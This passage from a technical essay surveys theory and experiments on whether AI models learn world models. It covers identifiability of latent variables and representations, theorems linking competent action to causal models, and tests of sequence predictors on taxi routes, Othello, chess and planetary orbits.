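To learn about the coins themselves, we would need the data to determine the latent variables. Without further assumptions they usually don't. Suppose a program draws pictures of a ball from two independent random numbers, its height h and its brightness b, which both follow a standard bell curve. Now define

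u = (h + b) / √2 and v = (h − b) / √2.

Like h and b, u and v are independent and follow the same bell curve. A second program could generate u and v at random, work out h and b from them, and then draw the ball. It would produce the same pictures as the first program, equally often, but neither u nor v would be the height or the brightness. Any other rotation of h and b would work too.

The example also works if the variables follow other continuous distributions, because we can stretch each one into a bell curve, rotate the pair and then stretch them back. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that when observations depend on independent variables in an unknown nonlinear way, infinitely many sets of independent variables always fit. But if the dependence is linear and at most one variable follows a bell curve, we can use independence alone to recover the variables, except for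 their order and scale.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for methods that try to learn separate factors, such as an object's shape and colour, from unlabelled images. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. One would expect this if the data do not favour one set of factors.

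Data from varied conditions can supply the missing information. Suppose that in some of the pictures, the variance of the ball's height is four times as large, while its brightness varies as before. Height and brightness are still independent, but u and v now have a correlation of 0.6, so a model that treats u and v as independent no longer fits. Hyvärinen, Hiroaki Sasaki and Richard Turner proved a more general result in 2019. They assumed that the mapping from latent variables to observations is invertible, and that the latent variables are independent given an observed extra variable, such as the time or a label. If the distributions of the latent variables change enough with that extra variable, the data determine the latent variables up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each.

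This result can connect a model to the world as well as to other models. If the real process meets the assumptions, it is one of the models that fit, so the learned variables must match the real ones up to the permitted recoding. But a good fit does not prove that the assumptions hold. If height and brightness were correlated in reality, a model with independent variables might still fit the pictures by mixing the two.

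### Next-token predictors

The theorem about networks that give identical probabilities, mentioned earlier, is also a result about recodings, and its proof is short. In its last layer, a language model turns a text x into a vector f(x). It also stores a vector g(y) for each token y. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives the token's *logit*, the score that the model converts into a probability. For any two tokens y and y₀, this conversion implies that

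log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)].

If a second model with vectors f′ and g′ gives the same probabilities, its right-hand side must equal the first model's for every text and token. Enough tokens give as many independent equations as f(x) has entries, and solving them gives f(x) = A f′(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every text.

Nielsen and colleagues think that GPT-2's token vectors easily span the whole space, as the result requires, because there are about 50,000 of them, many more than the entries in each vector. The two models must use vectors with the same number of entries, but their designs can otherwise differ. The result implies that the models share whatever an invertible linear map preserves, including whether a linear probe can read a concept from the last layer. Distances and angles can still differ between the models, and the result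 does not cover earlier layers.

The guarantee fails for nearly equal predictions because differences between very small probabilities barely affect prediction error. Suppose two models agree about the likely next words, but one gives "zebra" a probability of one in a million and "quartz" one in a trillion, while the other swaps these probabilities. The divergence between the models is only about 0.00002 bits, but their logits for each of the two words differ by almost 14, and the guarantee relates the models' vectors through their logits. Nielsen and colleagues use this in their 2025 proof. They shuffle a model's token vectors to get a second model, then make the token vectors longer and longer, which shrinks the divergence but leaves the mismatch between the two models' text vectors unchanged.

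A different measure of closeness restores the guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that if two models have nearly equal logits, their last-layer representations must be close to linearly related, provided the logits vary in enough directions. They also proved that a small divergence implies nearly equal logits if neither model ever gives any token a probability below some floor τ. With natural logarithms, the average squared distance between the logits is then at most

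4 (log τ)² / τ × divergence.

In practice this bound guarantees very little. With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the bound is at least 23 million times the divergence. The divergence would have to be less than about 0.00000004 to guarantee an average squared distance below 1.

The difference also appeared in their experiments on *distillation*, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher. Some students were trained in the usual way, to minimise the divergence between their probabilities and the teacher's, and others were trained to match the teacher's logits. In one experiment with images, linear probes recovered the teacher's concepts much better from the students trained on logits. A student trained on probabilities can therefore imitate the teacher's predictions well and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher.

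Two other recent results go beyond the last layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) gives an approximate guarantee for representations at any layer of a broad class of models, including next-token predictors. The representations can still differ by a rigid transformation, such as a rotation, which preserves distances as well as straight lines. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) proves that if two language models have similar logits, the marginal influence of each input token on the output is nearly the same in both. The proof assumes that the next token depends sufficiently on the one just before it, that each model responds smoothly to changes in its input, and that a token's influence fades with distance. It also requires similar logits, which two models may not have even when their prediction errors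 are almost identical.

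## Theorems that derive a world model from competent action

Researchers have also proved theorems showing that an agent that does well at its tasks must have some kind of world model. Good actions could be stronger evidence of one than good predictions, because choosing well between two actions depends on what would follow from each, including the one the agent doesn't take.

### The good regulator theorem

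The oldest of these results comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances. In the theorem, the outcome depends on the system's state and the regulator's response. Regulation succeeds if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator to achieve this always gives the same response to the same state.

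Conant and Ashby's proof starts with a regulator that sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes more predictable, so this regulator is not the best possible. All the responses that a best possible regulator gives to one state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and we can drop all but one of them. This leaves a function from states to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

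That is a very weak sense of "model", because the function can be constant. If a cellar stays at 12 °C whenever its door is closed, a regulator that always keeps the door closed is optimal, but its response carries no information about the weather. A regulator that kept the cellar at a steady −40 °C would also be optimal, since entropy measures only how much the outcome varies. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

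In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) says Conant and Ashby's paper on the theorem has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper. Modeling a system usually means reconstructing its variables or structure from limited information, and the theorem doesn't show that a regulator must do this. In the thermostat example from *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the state is the fluctuating outside temperature, which the thermostat measures directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

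### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, reached a much stronger conclusion by requiring an agent to do well after many changes to its environment. Their agent makes one decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on a set of variables that affect one another, some of them hidden. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable, shifting its value, or choosing at random between several such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no practice in the new conditions. Its *regret* is the best possible agent's expected payoff minus its own.

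If an agent has zero regret after every such change, then in almost all environments its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, is enough to work out the causal links and probabilities among all the variables that affect the payoff. If its regret is small but not zero, the policy gives these probabilities approximately, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Weak causal links may not be detectable from the policy. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret.

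The earlier example of video games and aggression shows how a policy can reveal a causal effect. An agent must bet on whether a child it can't see is aggressive. It knows that someone has made the child play violent games and that, with probability 1 − q, someone has also made the child calm. Let p be the chance that a child who was made to play, but not made calm, is aggressive. The child is then aggressive with probability q × p, so the agent should bet on aggression only if q is greater than 1/(2p). We can raise q from zero to one and see when the agent switches to betting on aggression. If the games cause the aggression, p is 0.9 and the agent should switch at about 0.56. If aggression causes the playing, or both have a common cause, p is 0.5 and the agent should bet against aggression whenever q is below one.

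All three causal models fit the original data perfectly, so an agent that learned only from those data could not know when to switch. Richens and Everitt therefore say that adapting to new conditions involves a hidden problem of causal discovery (working out which variables affect which).

The theorem's premise is demanding because the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Anyone who has established this already knows that the agent responds correctly to a great many interventions. The conclusion still goes further, because one agent's decisions determine the relations among variables that it may never observe. The words "almost all" exclude some special cases. If one variable affects only how widely a second varies, and the payoff depends only on the second's average, the best decision is the same whatever the first variable does, so no policy would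 reveal the link.

### Pursuing many goals

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. This assumption holds for labelling images but not for moving a robot. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) therefore studied agents that change their environment. The environments have finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, and an agent can get from any state to any other. They are also *fully observed*, meaning that the agent sees the environment's complete state.

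The agents pursue goals made up of sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine through a series of steps or finding an engineer, either of which would count as success for a maintenance robot. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's. If the best possible robot would succeed half the time, a robot with a failure rate of at most 0.2 must succeed at least 40% of the time.

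Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy approximately determines the environment's transition function. Their proof describes a procedure that extracts each transition probability from the agent's choices.

Suppose we want to know the probability p that a robot's push opens a stiff door, which swings shut after each opening. We give the robot the goal of flashing a green or red light and then pushing the door 25 times, with at most k openings if the light was green and more than k if it was red. Any two different first actions could replace the lights. Once the robot has flashed a light, it cannot influence the number of openings, so it should choose the light that matches the more likely result.

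If p is 0.3, the chance of at most six openings is 34% and the chance of at most seven is 51%. A perfect robot will therefore flash red for every k up to six and green from seven onwards. Dividing seven by 25 gives an estimate of 0.28 for p. We need to see only the robot's first action for each k, so it never has to push the door. Each push takes two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. Flashing the light adds one more, so a goal with 25 pushes has a depth of 51.

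An imperfect robot may choose the less likely result, provided that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the other. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may flash either light whenever both results have a chance of at least one third, so its switching point is less informative. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate of p is never more than

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

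For a perfect agent and goals of depth 51, the error bound simplifies to √[p(1 − p)/25]. If a transition has a probability of 0.5, the estimate is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of it. The actual error in this case is at most 0.04, because a perfect agent's switching point is always within one of the average number of openings. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound is 0.02, which is twice the probability.

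Rare transitions are hard to estimate because the agent doesn't need to know much about them. If the door opens on fewer than 2.7% of pushes, it will more likely than not stay shut for all 25 pushes. A perfect robot then flashes green for every k, whether the door opens on 2% of pushes, on 1% or never. To guarantee an estimate within a tenth of the true value when the probability is 1%, the test would need 9,900 pushes, or a goal of depth 19,801.

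Longer goals can offset a high failure rate. Even if δ is 0.99, the error for a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.1 when the goals involve 2,500 pushes. Some AI agents are *model-free*, meaning they learn which actions work without building an explicit model of the environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that such agents must still learn a model implicitly to succeed at a wide range of long goals.

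They tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. Yet when they used goals with depths up to 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model from an agent's choices. But because these agents had explicit world models and planned with them, it doesn't test whether model-free agents acquire one.

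### Immediate outcomes

The depth of the goals matters because the choices of an agent that optimizes only for the next step need not reveal any transition probability. Richens and colleagues prove this with an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever those effects are, so even a perfect short-sighted agent's choices are consistent with any value of a given transition probability.

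When actions do differ, the agent's choices show which one is more likely to achieve an immediate goal. They still don't limit either probability, since the two could be 2% and 1%, or 99% and 98%. The either-or goals avoid this problem because the agent has to compare different numbers of successes for the same action.

### Average performance and hidden states

An agent that does well overall may still fail badly at a few goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) therefore assumes only that regret is low on average, and allows agents to choose at random. Nayebi treats each goal as a bet and defines regret as the agent's shortfall from the best possible chance of success, divided by that best chance. If an outcome has a 90% chance, always betting against it gives a regret of 89%, so an agent with a regret of 5% can bet the wrong way only about 6% of the time. If the outcome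 has a 51% chance, an agent can always bet the wrong way with a regret of only 4%. Low regret therefore shows that an agent usually bets correctly when one outcome is much more likely than the other, but not when the two are almost equally likely.

In fully observed environments, this is enough to recover the transition function approximately. Nayebi's bound on the average error includes a term that shrinks as the goals get longer and a term proportional to the average regret that does not. An agent that does very badly on a few goals may know nothing about the transitions they test, and lengthening those goals would not change that.

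The transition function gives the effects of interventions, as long as choosing an action counts as one, but Nayebi proved that it doesn't generally answer counterfactual questions. For example, suppose two doors each open on half of all pushes because of a hidden latch that resets before every push. In one version, the latch locks either both doors or neither, and in the other, it always locks exactly one. A robot that has just found the left door locked should conclude that the right one was also locked in the first version, but unlocked in the second. The transition probabilities are the same in both versions, so any given policy does equally well in both, whatever the goal, and competent action can't reveal how the latch works. The transition function does answer counterfactual questions in environments where the outcome of every action is certain.

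Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent with the right transition function can plan perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous variables affects the other. Their earlier theorem shows that an agent does need this knowledge to adapt to changed environments, so adapting takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment.

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when an agent sees only part of the state. Nayebi addresses this case by having the agent bet on *tests*, that is, on whether a given sequence of actions would lead to a given observation. Low average regret again implies that the agent usually makes the right bet when one outcome is clearly more likely. But these bets don't reveal the agent's probabilities, since it should bet the same way on a 60% chance as on a 90% one.

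Nayebi recovers the probabilities by giving the agent a choice between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the bet to a 65% lottery but not to a 75% one acts as if the observation's probability were between 65% and 75%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises this limit to 0.15.

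An agent with a partial view also needs memory. For example, a corridor might look the same from both ends, but turning left leads to a robot's charger 75% of the time if the robot came from the kitchen and only 25% of the time if it came from the hall. A robot that can't remember where it came from has to bet the same way in both cases, so its average regret is one third. Any robot with lower regret must remember where it came from. The same argument applies when the rules of a task change, because the agent must track which rules are in force. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to emotions, but the proof shows only that the agent's memory must record these differences.

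In these cases, Nayebi recovers a model of the agent's future observations, which need not include their hidden causes. For example, if the coin machine makes a new choice between its two bent coins every morning, an agent could do well on any set of bets on the flips without representing two coins.

Nayebi also proved that two agents must sort past experiences into the same groups in memory if both agents' regret on the same bets approaches zero and neither remembers more than it needs to make the clear-cut bets correctly. Their memories can then differ only in how the groups are labeled. Nayebi suggests that this may help explain why separately trained networks often have similar internal states.

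The condition on memory is strong. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make a distinction that its goals never test. Such a theorem doesn't prevent extra distinctions either. If one robot also remembers the colour of the corridor walls, which doesn't affect any bet, its memory separates experiences that another robot's memory groups together. Both robots could still have zero regret.

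### How much one goal reveals

A policy for a single goal can also carry information about the environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated exactly how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Their agent's reward depends on the state, and its policy assigns one action to each state, so n states and m actions allow mⁿ possible policies. An observer who knows nothing about the environment treats all transition functions as equally likely, then learns which policy is best.

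In almost every environment, exactly one policy is best. Each policy is best in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely one where another is best. With m actions and n states, there are mⁿ policies, so learning which one is best narrows the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ and provides n log₂ m bits of information. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, whether the agent maximises its total, discounted or average reward.

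An environment with 20 states and five actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, but the best policy for one reward carries only about 46 bits of information about all of them together. Those bits may consist entirely of comparisons between actions. So if the agent could start in any state, a policy that is best for a single step can carry n log₂ m bits (for n states and m actions) without limiting any one transition probability.

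Writing the policy down as a list with one action for each state also takes n log₂ m bits. Everything in the list is therefore information about the environment, but an agent needs only the list to follow the policy. Harwood and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about the form of an internal world model.

### From policies to networks

The other theorems don't show what form the model takes either. Richens and colleagues extract transition probabilities from how an agent responds to many hypothetical goals, without looking inside it. They argue that a network's activations must encode a world model because its policy depends on them. But when the network pursues one goal, its activations only need to contain the information required for that goal. The rest could be spread across its weights in a form that no simple probe could read.

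A table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem's conditions, much as the tic-tac-toe table predicts every board. Competence can therefore show that a system has an accurate transition function under a behavioural definition, but not that it has the internal states that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require. Richens and colleagues also state that an agent need not use the encoded model to plan.

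It is hard to check that a real agent meets the conditions of these theorems. Calculating its failure rate requires knowing how well the best possible agent would do, which usually depends on the transition probabilities themselves. We could instead watch the robot carry out its goals, but anyone who sees it push the door 25 times can count how often the door opens and doesn't need the theorems. In practice, researchers would test an agent on some goals and infer that it does about as well on the others. This is again an inference from success in a limited set of cases, and researchers would have to justify it before applying the theorems.

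Most of these theorems don't apply to a system that only predicts. The one by Richens and Everitt covers tasks such as classification, because choosing a label is a decision. But it requires the system to keep doing well after interventions on every relevant variable, and the digit classifiers that relied on colour instead of shape didn't meet this condition. A language model's low loss on ordinary text also doesn't show that it could achieve a wide range of goals. If people use the model as an agent, they have to test that ability separately.

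## Sequence predictors tested in worlds with known rules

Researchers can test a system that only predicts by training it on data from a world whose rules they already know. They can then work out the true state after any sequence, put the system in situations that were rare in its training data, and check whether it still follows the rules. Such experiments help test the no-miracles premise that inaccurate systems rarely predict well.

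### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In 2024 Vafa and colleagues applied their definition of recovering a world to the streets of Manhattan. The definition requires a model to have exactly the right set of allowed moves in every state. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers on these routes to predict the next direction. One training set contained only shortest routes, another had routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third had random walks.

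All the networks did very well by the usual measures. The turn each network rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. A linear probe on a network's last layer identified the taxi's current intersection in at least 91% of cases.

A legal turn is weak evidence that a network knows where the taxi is, because many intersections allow the same turns. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, implies that for any two distinct states in a world like this, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other. That sequence may be several moves long, so Vafa and colleagues tested longer continuations.

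Their merging test uses two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so the map allows the same continuations after both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after the first route and checked whether it still gave each turn a probability above 1% after the second. A single exception counted as a failure. Their separating test uses two different states and looks at continuations possible from only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also allows from only that state. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that match the map.

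| Training routes | Merging | Separating (precision) | Separating (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 35% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 5% | 37% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on random walks separated different states almost perfectly, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. When the researchers looked only at the next turn, its score for merging such routes was 100%, so a test of single predictions would have missed the problem.

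The last three columns give the results when the researchers replaced some of a network's turns with random legal ones that still left a way to reach the destination. The shortest routes in the training data had about 40 tokens on average, so if each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about two-thirds of routes will have none. The fall from 99% to 69% therefore suggests that the network rarely recovered from even one detour.

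Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route could not continue without it. The map for the random-walk network had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't explain the false streets. Still, the drawing method added those streets, and the network may not contain any single map.

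The separating test is somewhat unfair to the networks trained on shortest routes. Legal but wasteful turns almost never appear in their data, so even a perfect predictor of those data would give such turns a probability near zero, and the test would count them as forbidden. This is a weaker excuse for failing to merge states, since the shortest way onward doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes a related problem for models trained on an expert's actions. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, a model can reach zero training error without using the actions as input, because the data contain no examples of what a different action would do.

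Changes to the training method have helped only slightly. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) used shortest routes to train transformers to predict eight tokens ahead instead of one. They also penalised the networks when their predicted internal states differed from the states they later reached. The merging score rose from 10.8% to 14.3%, and the share of valid routes with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%. A linear probe identified the current intersection 97% of the time in the improved network, so a good probe score guarantees little about merging.

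Vafa and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between training sets in the board game Othello. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. A transformer trained on championship games scored zero on a test of whether it treated openings that lead to the same board as equivalent, while one trained on random legal games scored 98%. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the first network completed 5% of games legally and the second completed 97%. Both networks had performed similarly on earlier tests.

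Language models also solved tasks without reliably treating equivalent states alike. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about three people in three seats. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently in only 21% of cases.

These tests require a world with finitely many states. They also use only a network's outputs, so they can't distinguish a network that has lost track of the state from one that tracks it internally but still produces bad outputs.

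### Chess games chosen to cause errors

Random detours may miss a network's worst mistakes. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) instead search for legal sequences that lead a network to break the rules. They call a network *sound* if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence, so a single counterexample proves it unsound.

Researchers trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves, varying the training method and the kind and number of games. On test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Each network then played Black against an adversary that always made legal moves. On each turn, the adversary checked the probabilities the network would assign to replies to each available move, then chose the move that made some illegal reply most probable.

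None of the 24 networks was sound. One network, trained in the usual way on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this adversary, compared with 67% against an opponent that moved at random. An opponent that always played the move to which the network gave the lowest probability, a method Vafa and colleagues used for some of their detours, caused an illegal move in only 52% of games. A network can therefore handle detours and still have serious gaps.

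A network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess looked much safer when games began with openings from its training data. The adversary succeeded in fewer than 40% of those games, but in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity think the network had seemed sound because its moves tended to lead to familiar positions. Many networks also became extremely unreliable after about 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The legality of a chess move doesn't depend on how long the game has lasted, so these networks were not relying on the board alone.

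An illegal move alone doesn't show what caused it. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the board from each network's activations, then used an attack that tried to make the probe misread the board. Of the illegal moves this attack produced from the network trained on 10 million random games, only 14% would have been legal on the board as the probe read it. The network's activations therefore usually contained enough information to rule out the illegal move it played.

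A network that knew only one legal move in each position would also count as sound, while a network that knew nearly all the rules would fail because of one rare mistake. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) measures average performance instead, and its results are more favourable. A network with a perfect record on familiar positions made legal moves 99.36% of the time in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and 95.96% of the time in Horde, where one side has a mass of pawns. Some of the errors involved pinned pieces, which cannot move because that would expose the king. It would be hard to do this well by remembering games. Even so, a network that is right 96% of the time has only about a 20% chance of making 40 legal moves in a row, if its errors are independent.

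Both sets of results fit what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a local world model, which covers some states but not others. A network may handle most chess positions well, with the adversary finding positions that it handles badly.

### Orbits and the inductive bias probe

In games, a predictor only has to get the next move right. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits can apply what it has learned to a different task. Vafa explained in an interview for MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that Kepler's and Newton's models predicted orbits about equally well, but Newton's ideas also applied to new problems.

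The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

A high R² is easier to achieve here than it sounds, because planets usually move little between observations. Predicting that each planet stays where it is removes more than 99.8% of the squared error from always guessing its orbit's average position. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of the stay-still prediction for the next step, and about 1,000 times smaller for 100 steps ahead.

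To test what the transformer had learned, the researchers developed the *inductive bias probe*. It retrains the whole network on small invented tasks, whereas an ordinary probe reads a frozen network. The same paper illustrates the method with a simpler world, which Vafa compares to a frog moving along a row of lily pads and calling out "left", "right" or "stay" as it goes. If the frog starts on the first pad, then "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave it on the second.

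The researchers give each pad a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences with the correct labels and record the labels it gives to new sequences. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time. The examples may not determine every label, so the researchers look for a pattern across the copies instead of scoring each answer. If the network generalises by pad, each copy should give matching labels to "right, right, left" and "right, stay", which both end on the same pad, and the copies should often give different labels to sequences that end on different pads.

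The networks did fairly well with only two or three pads. With five pads their scores fell, although the next move they rated most likely was still always legal. A transformer scored 0.48 for treating sequences that end on the same pad alike and 0.68 for distinguishing sequences that end on different pads, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

For planets, the invented tasks were linear functions of the Newtonian state (relative positions, relative velocities and masses). The researchers compared the transformer with an *oracle*, a simple learner that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

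They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r².

The network's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a short formula to describe them in each of five samples of predictions for simulated solar systems, and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three did not include distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when it used predictions from a simple method that had the true state. Another transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, also produced a wrong law.

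Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because all five samples came from the predictions of a single fine-tuned network. The five formulas may show only that no short formula describes those predictions well. The researchers also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, positions and a few force values, and the models mostly predicted the remaining forces poorly. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so this result doesn't show that the models lacked Newton's law.

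### Othello boards with the same legal moves

The inductive bias probe can also suggest what a network has learned instead of the expected state. Vafa and colleagues applied it to five types of network trained on 20 million Othello games. More than 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves, but the networks scored low on the probe.

The researchers suspected that the networks grouped boards by their legal next moves, since two different boards can allow exactly the same ones. They therefore tested separately how well the networks distinguished boards with the same legal moves and boards with different ones. The transformer scored 0.46 on boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on the others, and all five types of network scored lower on boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the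 incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different moves later, so a perfect predictor must eventually distinguish them. But a transformer receives every move played so far again at each turn, so its last layer needs only the information relevant to the next move. This may be why the grouping appears.

Training on prediction did not improve the transformer's scores on the probe. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.84 at distinguishing boards, compared with 0.62 for the trained one, and the two were about equal at treating sequences alike when they lead to the same board. But when the researchers taught both to judge which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on prediction was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one that started with random weights. Training on prediction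 had evidently given the transformer useful information about the board that its probe scores did not reflect.

### What fine-tuning can hide or add

The inductive bias probe fine-tunes the network, so it tests how the network learns a new task. A poor result could mean that the original network never represented the relevant state, or that fine-tuning destroyed the representation. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that fine-tuning destroyed the representation in the orbit experiment.

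Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment with a transformer of the same size, but froze its weights and trained only a linear probe on its activations. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so some of the accuracy came from the network's processing. After full fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.05. They found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance but not of mass.

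They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That could explain the poor results for our solar system, which has only one star. It doesn't so easily explain the five wrong formulas, because Vafa and colleagues say the stars in the data behind those ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass.

Internò and colleagues did not recover the whole of Newton's law either. The formula they extracted from the frozen network had a 1/r² term plus a leftover term that depended on distance and mass, and the probe's typical error was still about 25%. Their result strongly suggests that the network had learned something about force, but it doesn't show that the network used force to predict orbits.

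Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In another of their experiments, none of the networks predicted simulated supernovas well. A linear probe on the frozen activations failed to recover the internal energy, with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably by adding information the network had lacked. So results after fine-tuning, good or bad, don't directly measure the original model. For someone who plans to adapt a network to new tasks, though, those results may matter more than what the network contained before.

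### Ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, give another reason why the orbit network did badly. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this layout only roughly. The best linear map from its token vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a rough layout would struggle to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

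New transformers took in and predicted coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding a little noise to the positions during training made the transformers much more stable.

The researchers then varied how many past positions a network could see. In principle, two are enough. If Δt is the time between observations, then approximately

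next position = 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the Sun's pull. In the units of this experiment, the acceleration is 1/r² towards the Sun. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, Δt is 0.2, and the planet's last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The Sun's pull moves it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is within 0.0002 of the true position.

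With more positions, a predictor can instead find the ellipse they lie on and continue around it without calculating a force. Every orbit in these data has the same central mass, so the size of the ellipse also determines how long the planet takes to go round.

| Positions the network can see | R² for the ellipse's shape and direction | R² for force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
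| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues measured these values with linear probes, taking the best result from any layer. They conclude that the long-context network has a Keplerian world model and the short-context network has a Newtonian one.

Both networks have the same information. Two positions and the time between them are enough to approximate the planet's velocity, and in these data its position and velocity determine the whole ellipse. The probes therefore show only which quantities are easy to read from each network, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that one network fits ellipses and the other calculates forces.

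If the interpretation is right, calling the ellipse model inaccurate would be misleading, because a single planet orbiting a fixed sun follows an ellipse. For every orbit in the training data, the two models imply the same next position, so they agree on the transition function. They differ in mechanism, because the ellipse model describes the whole orbit but does not represent what bends the planet's path at each moment.

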